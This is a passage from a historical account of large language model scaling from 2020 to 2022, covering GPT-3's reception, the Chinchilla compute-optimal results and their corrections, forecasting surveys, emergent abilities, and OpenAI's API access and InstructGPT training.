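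The most influential criticism was mainly about costs. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues published in March 2021, asked whether language models could be too big. It argued that:

- training uses a great deal of energy, and the people who bear the environmental cost are often not those who benefit
- web text over-represents the people who post most, and the datasets are too large for anyone to check
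- readers see a mind behind fluent text, when the model is stitching together word patterns without reference to meaning (the "stochastic parrot" of the title)

The paper recommended weighing these costs first and spending more on carefully chosen data. These arguments hold even if scaling works. The point about data was already well supported, because Brown and colleagues had found that GPT-3 associated 83 per cent of 388 occupations more strongly with men than with women. Instruction tuning has since made such output rarer without removing the bias in the training text. The comparison of language models to parrots has held up less well, for the same reasons as the octopus thought experiment.

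Gebru worked on AI ethics at Google where, as Bender remembers it, she constantly heard colleagues insist that OpenAI's model was bigger and that Google had to make a bigger one. She left in December 2020 after a dispute over the paper. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation.

### How language researchers reacted

Sam Bowman was one of 19 current and former language researchers whom Quanta Magazine interviewed. Before GPT-3, he was checking the results that teams submitted to a public leaderboard, and noticed that more and more of the progress came from scaling up old or simple ideas. He recalls that people usually assumed Transformers would not get much better than BERT without a new breakthrough.

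Accounts of GPT-3's reception conflict. Gwern wrote in 2020 that it had met "remarkably little interest from researchers", while R. Thomas McCoy, a linguist, remembers that everyone had just read the paper and was gossiping about it. They may be describing different months and different circles. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, from May 2022, Gwern recalls that the consensus was "disappointing" at first and that opinion improved over the next half-year as people saw what GPT-3 wrote. The paper won a best-paper award at a leading conference in December 2020.

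Most of the researchers who recall being shocked by GPT-3 describe using it. Chris Callison-Burch of the University of Pennsylvania tried it on problems from his students' dissertations and thought he could reproduce five years of a student's work in a month. Christopher Potts of Stanford set out to show with logic questions that GPT-3 was a "party trick", and had to tell his group that he had failed. Yejin Choi judged its common sense to be about two-thirds good, compared with near zero for GPT-2. They were speaking five years later, so hindsight may have influenced their accounts, but the details are specific and Potts's story is unflattering to him.

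Other researchers objected to studying GPT-3 at all. OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and charged for access, so outsiders could not inspect it or be sure of repeating a result. Bowman says that colleagues frowned on papers that were mainly about GPT-3, and some dismissed them as "API science". Anna Rogers, a computer scientist, gave up on a new benchmark because it seemed to her like testing a company's product for free. The worry about scientific method was reasonable, but because of it some of the people best able to judge the new models chose not to look closely.

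Several researchers recall that the field split into people for and against language models after the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. By then a fair number of researchers expected scaling to keep working. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises an October 2020 meeting where participants found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to continue well past GPT-3. In March 2021, *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report*, a widely read survey of AI, reported that the increase in scale "leads to surprising behavior".

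### Could anyone afford the trend?

Someone could accept every measurement so far and still expect progress to slow soon, because under the scaling laws continued gains require multiplying compute, and money is limited. Neil Thompson and colleagues made the academic case in July 2020 in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*, arguing that progress on current lines was quickly becoming unsustainable. Gwern objected that they had pieced together their curves from scattered papers instead of running controlled experiments, but the argument about limited money does not depend on those curves.

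Gwern estimated that GPT-3 cost about $5 million. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, the rate OpenAI measured up to 2017, and the price of compute had halved every two years, a single training run would have cost as much as the annual output of the American economy by about 2027. Gwern also guessed that GPT-3's loss was twice a human's and extended the scaling curve to estimate what it would take to match people at predicting text. This gave 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute, which would cost more than $10 trillion at 2020 prices.

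The argument was right that the pace could not last. Epoch AI later estimated that the compute behind the largest models grew four- to fivefold a year, compared with more than elevenfold on OpenAI's old trend. Even at the slower rate, compute grows several hundredfold in four years, and companies were willing to pay for it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. The argument also assumed that reaching a given loss would always take the same amount of compute. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI had found in May 2020 that, on a standard image-recognition test, better methods halved the compute needed to reach the same performance every 16 months.

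### Who followed, and when

Gwern thought Google Brain and DeepMind had the hardware, budgets and people to build GPT-3 first, and lacked only "the courage of their convictions". In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had already used about half as much compute as GPT-3. On 26 October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper, Gwern noted that nobody else had announced a comparable model larger than Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter one from that February.

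| Announced | Group | Model | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | Google | Switch Transformer | up to 1.6 trillion (sparse) |
| March 2021 | EleutherAI, a volunteer group | GPT-Neo | up to 2.7 billion |
| April 2021 | Huawei, China | PanGu-α | up to 200 billion |
| May 2021 | Naver, South Korea | HyperCLOVA | 204 billion |
| June 2021 | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Wu Dao 2.0 | 1.75 trillion (sparse) |
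| June 2021 | EleutherAI | GPT-J | 6 billion |
| August 2021 | AI21 Labs, Israel | Jurassic-1 | 178 billion |
| October 2021 | Microsoft and Nvidia | Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion |
| December 2021 | DeepMind | Gopher | 280 billion |

A sparse model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token, so its total parameter count is not comparable with GPT-3's. EleutherAI's models were far smaller than the rest, but anyone could download and study them, which answered some of the complaints about doing science through an API.

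DeepMind changed course faster than its publication dates suggest. According to its paper on Gopher, it trained the model, which was larger than GPT-3, in November and December 2020, but it did not announce it for a year. Gwern had asked that autumn, weeks before training began, whether something like GPT-4 was "brewing away" inside the company, and guessed that it wasn't. Gwern was right that DeepMind had not been the first to bet on scaling, but the company needed about six months to change course, and outsiders judging by publications could not have known.

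By then, some of the people with the strongest convictions about scaling had left OpenAI. Amodei, who had led the GPT-3 project, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021 with several colleagues. They included Brown, who was listed first on the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish, who, according to the paper's list of contributions, first predicted that a giant language model would keep improving. That May, the company announced that it had raised $124 million.

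A year later, Gwern found that researchers who had called GPT-3 disappointing because it gained so little were now calling such results boring because bigger models obviously do better. Gwern still thought that most people in deep learning had no interest in scaling and that many were hostile to it.

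## 2021 and 2022: results outrun expectations

By the end of 2021 several laboratories had followed OpenAI's advice of January 2020 and put most of their extra compute into larger models rather than more text. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. The Megatron-Turing model from Microsoft and Nvidia had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token for each parameter. In March 2022 Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that these models were several times too large for the compute used to train them, and that a smaller model trained on more text would perform better for the same compute. Researchers usually call the result Chinchilla, after the model the team trained to test it.

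### Three ways to find the best size

A laboratory with a fixed budget has to trade model size against the amount of training text. Beren compares this to photographing the sky through a telescope, where a wider aperture (a larger model) and a longer exposure (more text) both bring out fainter detail.

To measure the trade-off, Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

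1. They trained models of various fixed sizes, each for four different lengths of time. For any amount of compute, they could then look up which run had the lowest loss and note its size and its number of tokens.
2. They fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes on each. Models that were too small or too large for the budget both had a higher loss, so the results formed a valley, and the bottom of the valley gave the best size.
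3. They fitted one formula to the final losses of all the runs.

The formula was

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ and $D$ are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens, and $E$ is the floor. The second term is the loss that comes from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss that comes from limited text. Training takes about $6ND$ operations, so with a fixed budget $C$, the number of tokens has to be $C/6N$. Putting that into the formula and looking for the lowest loss gives

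$$N_{\text{best}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, the exponent is one half, and the model and the text should grow at the same rate.

| Method | Best model size grows as compute to the power | Best amount of text grows as compute to the power |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Fixed budgets | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| One formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
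| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.73 | 0.27 |

Hoffmann and colleagues advised developers with ten times the compute to make the model and the training text each about 3.2 times larger, whereas the 2020 advice had put most of the increase into the model. The fixed-budget method gave nearly the same result on a different collection of web pages and on computer code.

The third method had a problem. The published formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, although the other two methods implied about 20 and the team used 20 for Chinchilla itself. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They reconstructed 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their fit disagreed with DeepMind's, and one of DeepMind's lead authors then confirmed that the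 fitting program had stopped too early. The same fault had made the estimate look absurdly precise. DeepMind had given a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such a narrow range would take about 600,000 training runs. Their corrected formula is

$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

and it gives about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other methods. The correction also moved the estimated floor from 1.69 to 1.82, so the floor for language was still quite uncertain.

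### What GPT-3 should have looked like

Training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. With 20 tokens per parameter, $D = 20N$, so the compute is $6N \times 20N = 120N^2$ and the best size is

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{3.1\times10^{23}}{120}} \approx 5.1\times10^{10}$$

That is a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on about a trillion tokens. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

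Under the corrected formula, GPT-3's loss is roughly 0.191 above the floor and the smaller model's is 0.175. Loss falls so slowly with compute that, even with this small difference, a model with the better split could have matched GPT-3 using about 60 per cent of the operations. This is an estimate, because the formula describes DeepMind's text and tokenizer, not OpenAI's.

### Chinchilla against Gopher

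Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result by training a new model with about the same compute as Gopher. Their three methods gave a best size of 40 to 70 billion parameters for that budget. They chose 70 billion and trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens. The size estimates were a long extrapolation, since the largest fixed compute budget in their experiments was about one two-hundredth of Gopher's.

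| Test | Gopher (280 billion parameters) | Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| 62 varied tasks from BIG-Bench | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Reading comprehension, high-school level | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| Factual questions, with five examples | 24.5% | 31.5% |
| Last word of a long passage (LAMBADA) | 74.5% | 77.4% |

MMLU's questions have four answer options, so guessing gets 25 per cent. GPT-3 had scored 43.9 per cent, and experts in each subject average about 90. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss should have been only about 0.026 lower than Gopher's. If that is roughly right, a very small fall in loss came with a gain of 7.6 points on a broad exam, which fits Gwern's argument that the last small reductions in loss come from the hardest material. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on college mathematics, scoring 32 per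 cent to Gopher's 37.

Chinchilla also used a better training procedure and a slightly different tokenizer, and in a small test the new procedure alone lowered the loss. The better split of compute between model size and training data therefore probably doesn't account for all the gains. Hoffmann and colleagues also noted that they had only two comparable runs at this scale. Still, Chinchilla was a quarter of Gopher's size, beat it on nearly everything, and cost much less to run.

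The result meant that laboratories had to find more training data. By the first method's estimate, a model with 175 billion parameters needed 3.7 trillion tokens, and one with a trillion parameters needed about 21 trillion. Gwern predicted in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that parameter counts would now stop growing and that PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters from April 2022, would remain the largest dense (not sparse) model. In 2024 the largest model in Meta's Llama 3 series was dense and had 405 billion parameters.

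*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the 20-to-1 rule is optimal only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. A company also pays each time someone uses its model, and a small model is cheaper to run. Developers therefore often train small models on far more text than the rule suggests. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

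### Why the 2020 answer was different

Hoffmann and colleagues thought the main reason was the learning rate, which sets how far the training program shifts the parameters at each step. Programs usually raise it from near zero during a warm-up and lower it towards the end, because smaller steps late in training help the model reach a lower loss. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for about 130 billion tokens and used losses measured along the way. A model halfway through such a run has not yet had its learning rate lowered, so its loss is higher than it would be in a run designed to end there.

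This turned out to be a minor cause. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. They first imitated the 2020 method, then removed its suspected faults one at a time. The exponent in the table shows how fast the best model size grows with compute.

| Method | Exponent |
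|---|---|
| Imitation of the 2020 method | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Also counting the compute used by the final layer | 0.70 to 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Instead tuning the batch size and learning rate for each model size | 0.50 to 0.52 |

(The first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues originally found 0.88, and reached 0.73 by correcting for their large batches.)

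Three faults explain nearly all of the gap:

- The final layer turns a model's last vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues did not count its compute. That understated the cost of their largest models by about 10 per cent and of their smallest by about 90 per cent.
- Their warm-up lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model. For small budgets the best amount of text was about that or less, so small models had to keep training just to get past the warm-up.
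- With batches of half a million tokens, small models got only a few hundred updates.

The run with tuned settings kept the learning rate constant and still agreed with Chinchilla, so lowering the rate on a schedule can't be essential to the result.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They took the Chinchilla formula, left out the embedding table as Kaplan and colleagues had done, simulated models of the sizes studied in 2020, and got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78. Their own tiny models, with up to 4.6 million parameters, gave 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings. Omitting the table greatly understates the compute that small models need but hardly affects the figure for large ones, so the best size seems to grow faster than it does. Leaving out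 the embeddings had put networks of different depths on a single line, but it also contributed to the bad advice.

The effects of all these faults shrink as models get larger, so they distorted the results from small models most and misled everyone who used those results to plan a large one. Henighan and colleagues' results for images and video had seemed to confirm the 2020 advice, but Porian and colleagues note that those experiments shared two of the faults, the uncounted compute and the long warm-up.

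The corrected rule has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues noticed that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper differed by up to 15 per cent from those implied by the network designs it listed. They refitted the formula with three versions of the counts and got about 20 tokens per parameter each time. The exact formula is less certain, since *Skaling* (2026) combines the 2020 and 2022 formulas into one that predicted losses more accurately than Chinchilla's in most tests.

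### What forecasters expected

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, opened a contest to forecast AI progress. About 70 people entered through Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. The tests included MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from high-school mathematics competitions on which the best score at the time was 6.9 per cent.

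| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognising images that someone has altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters also gave ranges that they thought had a 90 per cent chance of containing the result, and the results for MATH and MMLU fell outside them. The MMLU result was already above the 63.4 per cent forecast for June 2023. On MATH, the forecasters had expected 52 per cent in 2025, which Steinhardt at first thought wildly optimistic. A Google system came close to that score three years early, on the day the 2022 forecasts fell due.

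The forecasters may not have tried very hard, since the prizes averaged about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from a group that had a good record and did not face that limit. The 2022 score on MATH was already at the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

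Scale explains only part of why these results beat the forecasts, though people often cite them as evidence that forecasters underestimated it. The Google system, Minerva, was a version of PaLM, which itself scored 8.8 per cent, below the forecast. Aitor Lewkowycz and colleagues at Google reported that further training on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics raised this to 33.6 per cent, and that having the model attempt each problem many times and taking its most common answer raised it to 50.3. The forecasters were probably about right on the effect of a bigger model but badly underestimated how much people could improve its results with such methods.

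Chinchilla set the MMLU record using no more compute than Gopher. Gopher's score of 60.0 per cent was already above the forecast for June 2022, and DeepMind had finished training Gopher in December 2020, eight months before the contest opened. The forecasters had no way to know that DeepMind already had a model that could beat their prediction.

Steinhardt thought that machine learning researchers would have done even worse, but he had no recorded predictions to check. His evidence was that he himself had expected slower progress than the forecasters did, and that someone had called MATH pointless when his group released it, because it was so far beyond what models could do. But the next year, in *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt compared forecasts for June 2023 and judged that the AI experts had done fairly well.

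### What language researchers believed

*What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives better evidence of researchers' views on scale. In May and June 2022, just before Steinhardt's first results came in, it surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that studies how computers handle language. Respondents agreed or disagreed with a list of statements and then guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with each.

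| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Language models could understand language in some non-trivial sense, given enough text and compute | 51% | 49% |
| Researchers should draw more on neighbouring sciences such as linguistics | 82% | 53% |

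The gap between what respondents believed and what they guessed their colleagues believed was largest for the first statement. They thought their field was evenly split over scaling, but about five in six of those who took a side rejected the claim. Half of respondents thought that solving some important problems would require structures from linguistic theory, and 61 per cent thought it likely that at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would draw on linguistics or cognitive science.

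The statement that 17 per cent agreed with allowed for all the compute and data that might exist this century, but it also required established techniques to be sufficient for every important problem. Someone who expected large gains from scale could reasonably disagree with it. In the same survey, 57 per cent agreed that recent large models were significant steps towards artificial general intelligence. The survey therefore shows that few language researchers accepted something like the strong scaling hypothesis, not that most of them thought scaling had stopped working.

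The answer format also partly explains the gap. People chose their guesses from five bands, such as 0 to 20 per cent, and anyone unsure would tend to pick one near the middle. That pulls the average guess towards 50 per cent for any view that is very popular or very unpopular, which would also help to explain the last row of the table. This effect probably can't account for a gap of 30 points.

Michael and colleagues counted 327 responses, about 5 per cent of the people who qualified by having written at least two recent papers in the field. Americans made up 58 per cent of the sample but only 35 per cent of the membership of the field's main professional association. Nearly three-quarters of respondents worked in universities, and 37 per cent had heard of the survey through Twitter. Among university respondents, 82 per cent thought private firms had too much influence, compared with 58 per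 cent of those in industry. Respondents who held this view were more likely to think the field focused too much on scale.

In May 2022 Gwern complained in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that many researchers hostile to scaling saw themselves as a powerless minority overrun by extremists. The survey supports that description. Sceptics were the large majority, but the well-funded laboratories and much of the public debate gave the opposite impression. A journalist who called a random language researcher in 2022 would probably have reached someone who thought the field was already too focused on scale.

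### How machine learning researchers changed their forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group led by Katja Grace, has asked machine learning researchers several times when AI will match people. It asked some respondents when there would be an even chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines would be able to take over every occupation.

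| Survey | Responses | Even chance for every task | Even chance for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

The two questions should have nearly the same answer, because an occupation is made up of tasks, but in 2023 the answers were 69 years apart. Researchers clearly did not have a settled date in mind, and the framing of the question affected their answers more than anything that happened between the surveys.

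Changes in the answer to a single question are more informative. Between 2016 and 2022, the average forecast for when AI could do every task moved by only one year, although the Transformer, the scaling laws, GPT-3 and Chinchilla were all published in that period. It then became 13 years earlier in little more than a year. ChatGPT and the much stronger GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys. The 2023 survey also drew on more conferences, so part of the shift may reflect a slightly different mix of respondents.

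Some of researchers' forecasts for particular skills were also too cautious. In 2016 they gave an even chance that AI could write a good high-school essay by 2026, and ChatGPT could do it in 2022.

### Smooth loss and sudden abilities

Steinhardt's forecasters could have used the scaling laws to predict a model's loss, but they had no reliable way to predict an exam score from it. In February 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic described it as a paradox that a large model's loss was highly predictable while its particular abilities were not.

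Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected examples of emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* in June 2022. They defined these as abilities that small models lack and large models have, so that nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' results. On MMLU, several families of models did no better than guessing up to about 10 billion parameters, and much better between 70 and 280 billion. Another example was GPT-3's jump in arithmetic. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more.

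"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also cited a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than guessing. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance, although the earlier results had made it reasonable to conclude that this design could not do the task at any size. A lack of improvement as models grew was therefore weak evidence that larger models would never acquire an ability.

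Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University, who later took part in the 2025 check of Chinchilla, argued in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers kept score. Their paper, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, won an award at a leading conference. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is $p^{10}$:

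| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 95% | 59.9% |

The left column rises steadily. The right column stays near zero for a long time, then rises sharply, although nothing sudden has happened inside the model. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench and found that more than 92 per cent appeared under two scoring rules, both of which give full marks or nothing. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer was to the right one, the scores rose smoothly with model size. With many more test questions, they could also see that the small models did better than chance. They also produced sudden "abilities" in ordinary image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

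Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this, noting that a model's loss on the right answers often improved while its score stayed flat. But they pointed out that jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests, where the model doesn't have to produce a long answer. Wei later added that people mostly care whether an answer is right. Someone who needs the sum of two numbers gets little from an answer with four of its five digits correct, so the jump matters to them even if the model's underlying ability improved smoothly.

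The dispute matters most for prediction. If ability improves smoothly even when scores jump, a laboratory could in principle measure it in small models and forecast when the score will rise sharply. Later work suggests that this is sometimes possible. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University trained more than 30 models and compared them by loss instead of size. Models with the same loss did about equally well on the tests, whatever their size, which helps to explain why Chinchilla could do things that people had associated with far larger models. On some tasks, though, models did no better than guessing until the loss fell below a certain level, even with smooth scoring rules. This counts against the view that every jump comes from the scoring. It also limits forecasting, because a laboratory learns where such a threshold lies only when one of its models crosses it.

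Schaeffer and another group of colleagues showed in 2024 that the probability a model gives to the right option is not enough to predict its score on a multiple-choice test, because the model must also give a lower probability to each wrong option. The probability of the right option can therefore rise smoothly for a long time without changing the model's answer.

In June 2024 Porian and colleagues still described predicting abilities from small models as an important open problem. That November Charlie Snell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, reported some progress. They fine-tuned small models on a task, which brought out the ability at a smaller scale, and used the results to predict when larger models would show it without fine-tuning. This worked for models with up to four times the compute, but GPT-3 took nearly fourteen times the compute of the next model down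 in its series.

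## 2020 to 2022: from restricted access to ChatGPT

Before late 2022 most people could judge large language models only from published test scores and selected samples, because the companies that trained the models decided who could try them. On 11 June 2020, two weeks after the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI opened the model to some outsiders through an application programming interface (API), which let a developer's program send text to OpenAI's computers and get back GPT-3's continuation. Developers could also type prompts by hand on a web page called the Playground. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research* reported that access would be free for two months, but only for customers OpenAI considered qualified.

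### The waiting list

OpenAI had eventually let anyone download GPT-2, but it offered GPT-3 through an API. Its announcement of the API (OpenAI, 2020) gave three reasons. Customers' payments would help fund the company's research. The largest models were so expensive to run that few outsiders could have used a copy anyway. And OpenAI could cut off a customer who misused the API, but it could not take back a published model. The commercial and safety reasons supported the same policy, so outsiders could not tell which mattered more.

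Customers also needed OpenAI's approval before releasing a product to the public. Reviewers asked how open-ended the product was, because OpenAI thought products that generated large amounts of text from any prompt were the easiest to misuse. OpenAI therefore spent the API's early years discouraging customers from building products like ChatGPT, which later made the company famous. The game designer Jason Rohrer ran a website, Project December, that let people set up their own GPT-3 chatbots, and one man used it to imitate his dead fiancée. OpenAI ended Rohrer's access in September 2021 after he refused to add filters and monitoring.

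In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products. By then OpenAI had received tens of thousands of applications for access to the API (OpenAI, 2020). By March 2021 more than 300 apps used GPT-3, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). One app summarised customers' comments for companies, and another answered questions from a broadcaster's news archive. Many people were therefore reading GPT-3's output without knowing it, and they could not tell from a search box on a news site that the model behind it could also write a poem or a program.

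On 18 November 2021 OpenAI (2021) dropped the waiting list for developers in the countries it supported, and said progress on safeguards such as a content filter and monitoring for misuse had made this possible. Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-3 gets a little bit more open* (2021) took this as a sign that OpenAI thought the model safe enough for wider use. New users got a small free credit and then paid about six cents per 1,000 tokens for the largest model. OpenAI's access restrictions therefore explain little of the public's unfamiliarity with GPT-3 in the last year before ChatGPT. Most people had probably not heard of it or did not want to sign up for a website made for programmers.

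### Copilot

In June 2021 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, released a preview of Copilot, which suggests the next lines of code inside a programmer's editor. It ran on OpenAI's Codex, a version of GPT-3 trained further on public code. In July Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI reported that a Codex model with 12 billion parameters solved 28.8 per cent of 164 short Python problems with one attempt at each. The original GPT-3 solved none. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2 per cent.

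GitHub restricted the Copilot preview at first, saying it wanted to learn how people used the tool and what it took to run it at scale. It opened Copilot to all programmers in June 2022 for $10 a month. By then more than 1.2 million developers had used the preview.

Code completion suited a model that had not been trained to follow instructions, because a half-written program contains most of the information about what should come next. Someone who wanted help with a difficult letter had no comparable way to use GPT-3.

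### Training GPT-3 to follow instructions

GPT-3 was awkward to use because, like any base model, it treated a request as text to continue. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI gave the example that someone who asked GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old might get something about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described how OpenAI dealt with this. They hired about 40 contractors and trained the model, which they called InstructGPT, in three steps:

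1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts. Some of the prompts came from users of the API and the contractors made up the rest. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts of this kind.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. The team then trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings by giving every answer a score.
3. The model from step 1 practised on prompts from a set of about 31,000. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning program adjusted the language model so that high-scoring answers became more likely.

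In the second step, a ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs in which the contractor preferred one answer to the other. For each pair the reward model's two scores, $r_w$ for the winner and $r_l$ for the loser, imply a probability that the contractor would choose the winner:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

Equal scores give a $P$ of 50 per cent, and a lead of 2 points gives 88 per cent. The reward model's training loss is the negative logarithm of $P$, the same kind of loss as in pretraining.

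The third step carried a risk. A reward model is only an approximation of what people like, and a language model under pressure to raise its score may drift into strange text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi(y)$ is the probability the model now gives its answer $y$, $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability the step 1 model gives the same answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero if the two probabilities are equal and $2.3\beta$ if the answer has become ten times as likely. The team also mixed some ordinary pretraining text into this step, because without it the model got worse at translation and some reading comprehension tests.

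To test the result, contractors compared answers to prompts from API users who had supplied no training prompts. They preferred the tuned 175-billion-parameter model to the original GPT-3 about 85 per cent of the time. They also preferred a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to the original, which was more than 100 times larger. Many of the test prompts came from people already using a tuned model, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results hardly changed on prompts written for GPT-3. A separate group of contractors who had produced no training data had similar preferences.

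### How much ability had been out of sight?

In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI described the training as a way of unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had. It reasoned that the training could not have taught the model much that was new, because it used less than 2 per cent of the compute and data of pretraining. Ouyang and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. More than 96 per cent of their data was in English and very little of it concerned code, yet the tuned model could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about programs. GPT-3 could do this too, but less reliably, and it answered one of their sample questions about a program around half the time.

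The comparison between the two 175-billion-parameter models is the best evidence of hidden ability, since they had the same pretraining. Prompting brought out part of that ability. Contractors preferred the tuned model to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, but only 71 per cent when Ouyang and colleagues put a well-chosen set of examples in front of each request to GPT-3. To find those examples, two of the researchers each spent an hour experimenting with the model and then compared their best attempts. A member of the public would not have done that, and so would have got much worse results from GPT-3 than OpenAI's researchers could.

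The 1.3-billion-parameter result reflects contractors' judgements of how well each answer served the request. An answer that attempts the task will usually beat one that strays from it, even if a more capable model wrote the second. Nearly half of the requests were for open-ended writing, where a model's knowledge matters less. The result therefore does not show that the small model knew as much as GPT-3 or could solve the same problems. On a test of truthfulness, the tuned model did slightly worse than an untuned model of the same size.

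Among the tuned models, contractors still preferred the largest. But Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the tasks their customers cared about, training on human feedback helped more than making the model 100 times larger, and took far less compute. People who judged the scaling hypothesis by trying GPT-3 were therefore judging both how much the model had learned and how well it followed requests, which instruction tuning improved.

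InstructGPT was still unreliable. When the researchers asked it why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories about the benefits before adding that there was no hard scientific evidence for them.

OpenAI had offered an early version of InstructGPT through its API since January 2021, and made the tuned models the API's default in January 2022. So for ten months before ChatGPT, anyone in a supported country could sign up and use a large model that followed instructions.

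### Google's LaMDA

Google had chatbots of its own but kept them inside the company. In January 2020 Daniel Adiwardana and colleagues described Meena, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on social media conversations. They asked people to rate whether its replies made sense and were specific to the conversation. Versions of the model with lower perplexity, and therefore lower loss, got better ratings, and perplexity accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in the ratings. This was early evidence that models become better to talk to as their loss falls, on a measure that ordinary people would recognise. Google declined to release a demonstration, citing the difficulty of making the model safe and unbiased.

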